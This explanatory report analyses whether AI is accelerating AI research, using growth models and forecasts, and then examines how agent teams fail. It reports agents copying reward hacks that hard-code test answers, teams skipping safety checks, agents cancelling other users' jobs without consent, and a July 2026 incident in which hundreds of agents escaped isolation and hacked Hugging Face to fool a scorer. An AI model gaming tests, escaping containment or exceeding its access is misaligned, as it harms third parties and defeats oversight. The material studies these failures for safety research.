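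Anthropic's August risk report sounded more certain in its public version than in its private one. Brinsa quotes the public version as saying that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning level.

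Once Anthropic releases a model that METR saw only as a set of scores, other groups can run the benchmarks themselves and check whether the model fits the steeper line. Their results would help confirm the pace of improvement but not its cause, and would come after Anthropic's staff had already used the model for months. Outsiders can't run this check on a model that Anthropic never releases.

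## Economic models and forecasts of the feedback loop

Anthropic's engineers merge many times more code than they did in 2024, but METR judges that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Economic models help explain why the pace of improvement has risen so much less than the amount of code. They also address the harder question of whether progress would keep speeding up if AI kept improving but a company hired no more people and bought no more chips.

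### How slow steps limit the gain

Suppose the team training a model to answer tax questions has a 40-hour job. Coding takes 32 of those hours, and choosing experiments and interpreting the results takes the other eight. Agents then make the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 3.2 hours and the rest still takes eight, so the whole job takes 11.2 hours and the team works about 3.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general result:

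speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the speedup is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. If coding took no time at all, the other eight hours would remain, so the team could never work more than five times as fast.

Several limits make the speedup in AI progress smaller than the speedup in engineering. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the engineering speedup at 1.6 times and the overall speedup at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

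Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work, which is rarely true for long. The tax team might once have argued for a day about whether the month-end errors came from too few examples or from the training method. Once an experiment takes an hour to set up, the team can test both explanations. Shifting effort like this makes the gain larger than Amdahl's law predicts. But the team may also spend some of the saved time on low-value work it would have skipped before.

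### What eight times as much code implies

In a July note for METR, Kwa tried to work out how much more researchers achieve from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding, that agents help with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time in the most valuable way. In the simplest version of his model, the value of a researcher's work is

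V = C^0.5 × N^0.5,

where C is the amount of code and N the amount of other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, V rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

If a researcher spends half their time coding and that coding becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1.8 times, because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. But a fixed mix cannot explain the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would have only twice as many hours for other work, and so would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff have either found uses for much more code per idea or produced a lot of code they don't need.

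Kwa also varied how easily extra code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. His formula gives these results for an eightfold rise in code:

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied coding speedup | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
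| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gain barely depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which frees nearly all the time they had spent on it. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code.

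The calculation is far more sensitive to changes in the value of a line of code. In METR's first trial with developers, those who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks, with a middle estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a gain of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that perhaps half of it has very little value, which would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a gain of 1.6.

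Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Agents already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness alone can't explain the later rise. This is good evidence that the increase isn't just longer code, but weaker evidence that the extra code is valuable. When code takes almost no effort to write, people may write it for enjoyment or to add features to products that don't contribute to research. A range of 1.6 to 2.8 seems more defensible than any single number. Under Redwood Research's formula, even 2.8 would make research only about 1.8 times as fast if compute stayed the same.

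### When progress sustains itself

In a feedback loop, better software does more research, which produces still better software. By contrast, a team that becomes three times as fast and stays at that speed has had a one-time gain. Ideas tend to become harder to find, and the feedback loop has to overcome this.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, gave a simple example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months. The papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though the doubling was harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last.

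Economists express the same idea with a growth equation:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × Rᵃ

A is the level of software, so doubling A halves the compute needed for a given result. R is research input and k is a constant. The exponent a sets how much extra research input speeds up discovery, and b sets how much harder discoveries become as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

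g = k × Rᵃ / Aᵇ

As long as people do the research, g stays steady only if R keeps growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep up a stable pace. If AI did all the research, better software would let the same chips do more of it. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

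g = k × A^(a−b).

Growth now speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The table shows both cases, and the case where a equals b, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | The same | 15% longer |
| Time until software is 32 times better | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
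| Time until it is 1,024 times better | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the broader case in which AI is enough to make progress speed up without more people or chips.

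In the third column, AI does all the research and progress still slows. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Slowing growth can still be fast in absolute terms, and software that improves 32-fold in 40 months could be hard for a company or government to manage.

Estimating a and b separately is difficult, but their ratio is easier to get at. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common method:

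r = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If growth is steady, r equals a/b, and the threshold is 1. In his 2023 talk, Davidson cited Epoch AI's work on image-recognition software, where a second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. This puts r just above 1, but he warned that the data were very noisy and might not apply to AI that could do research.

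### Whether labor can replace compute

The simple loop assumes that research needs only labor, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

Adding compute to the model can reverse the result. Redwood Research's formula gives labor an exponent of 0.55, so if compute for experiments stays fixed, growth speeds up only when 0.55a is larger than b. In the table's accelerating case, where a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, 0.55a is only 0.33, so progress would slow down.

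With a fixed exponent, research can still grow without limit if labor does. Research growth is much more limited if labor can hardly replace compute. The next table weights labor and compute equally, keeps compute fixed and uses the same measure of substitution as Kwa's model.

| How easily labor replaces compute | Research with 10 times the labor | Research with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
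| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times |

It is not known how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of its two models suggests that labor replaces compute easily, and the other suggests that it hardly does so at all. The models differ mainly in whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If experiments on small models reveal little about large ones, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for compute.

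Davidson regarded experiments' need for so much compute as the strongest objection to a software-led acceleration, but not a decisive one. He argued that with abundant labor, AIs could catch bugs before an experiment runs, stop unpromising runs early and spend weeks learning more from each result. Many improvements, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, also need little compute to develop. He thought software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all the researchers' work. Ten times the pace Epoch AI had measured by then would make training about 10,000 times more efficient in one year.

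He also had an answer to the delay from retraining models. If a company found a 10,000-fold improvement but needed three months to train a model with it, it could train for one month instead, giving up a factor of three and still getting a more than 3,000-fold gain.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so a shortage of compute can also limit the gains from better software. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If companies had found this method and then stopped adding compute, most of its benefit would never have appeared. Past growth in software efficiency may therefore overstate what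 AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson lists Epoch AI's article among several that treat this as an argument against a software-led explosion.

Davidson replies that the bias is small if companies measure efficiency every few months, because compute grows little between measurements. In another invented example, a new model appears to use 3.3 times less compute than the old algorithms would have needed, but the saving is only 2.5 times when measured at the old scale. In terms of growth rates, this correction lowers r by about a quarter. That matters little if r is 2, but if r is 1.2 it changes the prediction from acceleration to slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues question the bias for a different reason, suggesting that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected larger runs, and might look for other kinds if compute stopped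 growing.

Recent statements from Anthropic support parts of both positions. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had generally assumed more, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to quicken as AI takes over more work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

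These statements are good evidence that a company can advance quickly without enormous final training runs, but not that it could do so without many more chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration, which emphasizes growth in experiment compute, is compatible with everything Kaplan and McCandlish said.

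A company can also use better AI to earn more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop that could relieve the compute limit. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centers, and local opposition can stop data center projects. The paper cites at least 20 such projects in the United States that were canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

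### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much help AI would have to give researchers for the loop to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of software progress) > 1

The return to research is the ratio r. The paper takes software efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which gives r = 1. Capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one unit of software progress, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed one, each point must therefore raise research effort by

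1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper then roughly estimates the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was uncertain when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's research staff later reported working about four times as productively. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point added ln(4)/16, or about 9%. This is below the threshold. The fourfold gain was also probably an overestimate, and it covers only human work, which is just part of research effort.

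The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs, though. The paper lists estimates of software progress from 1.5 times a year, for small training runs, to Epoch AI's estimate of ten times a year. With tenfold growth and the other inputs unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. If research effort had grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to 25%. Research effort may well have grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

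The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. The informal polls at Anthropic fit that view. A rise from 4 times in March to 12 times in October would exceed the 15% threshold unless the models gained at least seven points in those months. The polls were emoji votes, which are too weak to establish this, but they show how quickly the answer could change. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a July note with the same title as the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's list of figures for companies to publish, such as how much they spend on running AI for research, is more useful than its conclusion about the present.

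Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If AI can reduce only half of the cost of training, overall efficiency can at most double, as under Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements that are easy to check, after which further gains depend on progress elsewhere.

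The loop could also accelerate without changing much outside AI research. An agent that gets better at writing fast training code helps build the next model, but that model may be no better at explaining month-end rules to an accountant. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration in coding, mathematics and other checkable work is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### A feedback loop or a one-time change?

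Companies' models could also have improved faster for reasons largely unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applies this explanation to Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still weak. Progress in Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. If coding agents had caused this, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up again too, since OpenAI also uses them heavily. Each company has had only one such speedup,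 so Anthropic may just have adopted the same training method later and then caught up.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for Anthropic's gains in spring 2026. One is that the company used an unusually large amount of compute for Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. McCandlish's statement makes this less likely, though it covers "most" models and may not include Mythos Preview. Todd also considers a feedback loop among researchers but doubts that it caused the gains.

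These alternatives could plausibly explain the start of the acceleration. They are harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI explains most of the present acceleration, though Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Future scores should help to separate the explanations. After a one-time change in training methods, scores should rise along a steeper but straight line. A line that keeps bending upward would suggest that a loop is getting stronger, unless compute and staff are also growing faster.

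Cotra points out that AI would have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady at the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce grows at about the old rate. She concludes that if the acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

Forecasters of recursive self-improvement often give dates for different events. Whitfill and Cunningham list the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who use the term for any feedback from a model to its own improvement. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun.

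The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, uses more exact milestones. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, roughly the point where a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

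*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of a much broader milestone from a panel surveyed in April and May. The panel included superforecasters, people with strong records of past predictions. The table lists these forecasts alongside OpenAI's target, a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a forecast from a model Kwa published in February.

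| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | AI that can build its own successor autonomously | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Kwa, for METR | 99% of AI research and development automated | Around 2032 |
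| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2047 (superforecasters) and 2050 (experts), if it happens this century |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The group's model may have underestimated the speedup, or the 1.7 figure may be too high. METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were only 1.3, which would probably be much less surprising under the group's forecasts.

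The forecasts based on the new figure are fairly close. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, while extending staff members' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 estimate, and a later date when also fitted to a lower estimate for May. All these methods extend trends from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

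The group's record so far is mixed. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the expected pace, later revised to about 75%. Yet Lifland and colleagues now judge the acceleration from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because an acceleration may start before it affects other measures.

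The dates given by OpenAI and the AI Futures Project are only months apart, and the difference could come from how each words its milestone. A company might call a system an automated researcher well before it would choose that system over all its human staff. If OpenAI means the easier milestone, its date is the more cautious of the two. OpenAI also set its target before METR published its assessment, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that the acceleration METR found is real and will continue.

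Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures model, so the two differ less in how they represent the loop than in their estimates of how far it has progressed. Kwa made his forecast before most of this year's evidence appeared, and his milestone of 99% automation is demanding. It would not be met if 2% of research still needed people, even though a company might already prefer its AI researchers to human ones.

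The gap between Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much larger. Their broad milestones are similar, but the dates may be 20 years apart. The panel answered before METR's report, but half a year of news is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The most important assumption is probably about whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon learn every other profession. Lifland and colleagues expect that it would. Someone who thinks that medicine, law or management requires experience that AI can't gather quickly could expect AI research to accelerate in 2027 and still place the broad milestone in the 2040s.

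Naam disputes an earlier step in METR-based forecasts. He thinks agents' time horizons are growing much more slowly on real work than on tests. If so, agents could keep setting records on checkable tasks while the parts of research that have no score still slow the whole, as the tax team's eight hours of judgment did. But if performance on real work lags the tests by only a year or two, his evidence would push the forecast dates back without overturning the forecasts.

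Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They disagree with the AI Futures Project partly about which steps are slow. A hospital or a tax office may take years to change how it works, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Institutions could therefore delay most of AI's effects on the economy and still do little to slow a feedback loop inside one company, unless that loop depends on outside money, chips or permission.

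## How agent teams fail

Agents that work together influence each other, and a team can behave worse than one of its members would alone. Researchers have shown this in experiments, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a real attack on another company. Economic models of the feedback loop leave out this influence between agents and treat extra agents simply as extra research labor.

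### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. In the accounting program, such a test might require an invoice for $100 plus 10% tax to come to $111. An honest agent reports the test or submits code that gives $110. A cheating agent adds an exception that returns $111 for that one invoice. The instructions banned such exceptions and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

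When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's last submission and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures can't establish that seeing the cheat caused the cheating. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on them would see more cheats and cheat more often even if seeing a cheat had no effect. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Each group of agents got the same problems and the same cheat, but one detail of the record differed between groups, so any difference in results larger than chance must come from that detail. Vaid also fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis before each experiment, which rules out picking the most striking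 comparison afterwards.

In one of these experiments, a single accepted cheat sharply raised the cheating rate of all three models tested. GPT-4.1 changed most, with a rise from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%. Luna's starting rate (30 of 68 agents working alone) was high because these agents had been told in one sentence that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

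Agents may copy an accepted cheat because acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Both seem to matter. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance than after. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

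Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors without any labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence that cheating neighbors cause agents to cheat, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network, and after that the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor.

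The experiments gave agents a test they couldn't pass honestly, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary projects. Models also differed in their responses. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how models compare may depend on the setting.

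### Safety checks that nobody makes

A team can also go wrong without any cheating. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

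(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Teams of one project manager and eight programmers missed more cases than a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but at most about five for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone or how the same team behaved on another task.

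Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because somebody else could act. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency when other people are present. The teams ran the finished program on patient data less often than single agents did, so they noticed fewer harmful results. When they did notice one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to a teammate.

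Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to about four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. But the model that labeled those behaviors had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which may have influenced the labels. The same analysis explained less of the gap on the news task.

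People usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. An agent assigned to update the tax tables shouldn't start rewriting invoices. The problem was that no agent was responsible for checking the whole system, and the most effective remedies addressed this directly.

A group chat helped somewhat with two models but was unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and authority to change any file, worked better, though the results were uneven for two of the five models. A safety specification from the project manager helped modestly. It seems to have made the programmers' decisions more cautious without leading them to test more. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the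 most reliable remedy.

The safety lead's success supports the explanation better than the labeled behaviors do, because the agents did more testing after the researchers changed who was responsible. However, the study used only Claude models and took the single agent's choice as the standard. A hospital might have reasons to balance cost against missed cases differently.

### When every user has a separate agent

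In an AI company, many researchers run their own agents but share the same chips. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this and three other settings. Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent handled everyone's requests, it achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't.

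Larger teams left more of the work undone. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

The gap was smaller in a setting closer to everyday programming, where four developers each wanted a fix merged before a release deadline. Separate Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for one agent serving everyone. The separate agents mostly merged fixes regardless of importance. Once they knew the release manager's priorities, they did slightly better than the single agent had.

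The separate agents did worse partly because each started with only one request, while the single agent saw them all. But in a simulated clinic, telling separate Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The best remedy differed between settings, so a company would have to find out what its own agents get wrong.

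### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Researchers had set up all of these teams on purpose, but in July a group of OpenAI's agents formed without anyone intending it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models escaped their isolated environments during internal tests of hacking ability. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

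Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents' written reasoning shows that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

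In both the incident and Vaid's experiments, agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly and peers who were already breaking the rules. More than 90% of the agents active in the group at the height of the attack joined the attack quickly, although they recognized that it was outside their task. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others. Nobody ran the same tests with agents that couldn't communicate, so it's unclear how many would have attacked other companies on their own.

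The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The agents later gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, but the outside investigation did not cover this, so the only public account is OpenAI's. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to early warning signs. By October, a wider review had led it to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

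### Pausing and restarting training

On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller runs could resume under stronger isolation and monitoring, but the largest planned run had to wait for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

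On August 7, early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the resulting slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading lab holding back a model specifically over such concerns. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that its researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The restrictions therefore slowed work on Astra much more than training research as a whole.

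In September, another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident, but it again paused training of its most capable models. It tightened security, barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. Reuters reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1. A second incident so soon after the first suggests that the summer's repairs were incomplete.

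### How flaws could pass from one generation to the next

Agents now write much of the code that companies use to build new models, so later models might inherit their mistakes and bad habits. For example, an agent might misread a month-end rule and write the same error into both an accounting program and its tests. If the company trains its next model on that code, the model may learn the wrong rule too. If it does, the error will affect what it accepts as correct when it writes tests and reviews work for its own successor.

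This is an argument about what could happen. Researchers have observed some of the steps but not the whole chain.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An agent makes a mistake or cheats | Common in tests and real projects |
| Other agents copy it | Shown in Vaid's experiments, with similar behavior in the July incident |
| Training strengthens it | OpenAI found a case that may have contributed to the July incident |
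| The next model accepts the same flaw when it judges work | Not observed as part of such a chain |
| Flaws build up over several generations | Not observed |

In its investigation, OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated in complex ways during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and that training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

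Copying between agents seems to fade more easily. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% among those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% among the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate after an accepted cheat was 39%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. None of these experiments changed the models, so it is unknown whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered training data.

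Whether flaws build up depends on how many each generation catches. Suppose each generation inherits the flaws earlier ones missed and adds 10 of its own. The table compares two companies that both start by finding half of the flaws. One company's checks get worse because flaws have entered its tests and reviewing models, while the other's get better.

| Generation | Worsening checks: share found | Flaws found | Flaws left | Improving checks: share found | Flaws found | Flaws left |
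|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 40% | 6 | 9 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 30% | 6 | 13 | 70% | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 | 19 | 80% | 12 | 3 |

The company with worsening checks finds five or six flaws in each generation, so its records look stable while the number of flaws left in its systems almost quadruples. The other company reports more flaws with each generation even though its systems are getting safer.

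### Could better agents repair the flaws?

One reason to expect checks to improve is that more capable agents are also better at finding faults. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety too. In September, agents testing its restricted environments found flaws that the company could then fix, and the tests also exposed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Axiom's agents found a faulty step in a proof from 1986. Honest agents can also restrain others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two.

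The reply is most convincing where something outside the agents can check their work. For example, whether an agent got out of a restricted environment doesn't depend on what its reviewers believe. When agents misread a month-end accounting rule, there is no such test unless an accountant supplies one. People also need to confirm that repairs work. METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems after a separate review, and Reuters notes that they had not verified the company's fixes. OpenAI says it can't assume that progress in safety will keep pace with capabilities.

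A company could find out whether its checks are getting better or worse by repeating the planted-fault test for reviewing models with every generation. The accountants, not the agents, would have to write the faults and keep the answers. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of mistakes people had thought to plant.

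## Rules, thresholds and limits on the pace

Planted faults can show whether people and reviewing models still catch mistakes, but somebody also has to decide what the agents may do. People had much of that control automatically when they wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves, but they have to maintain it deliberately once agents do the work.
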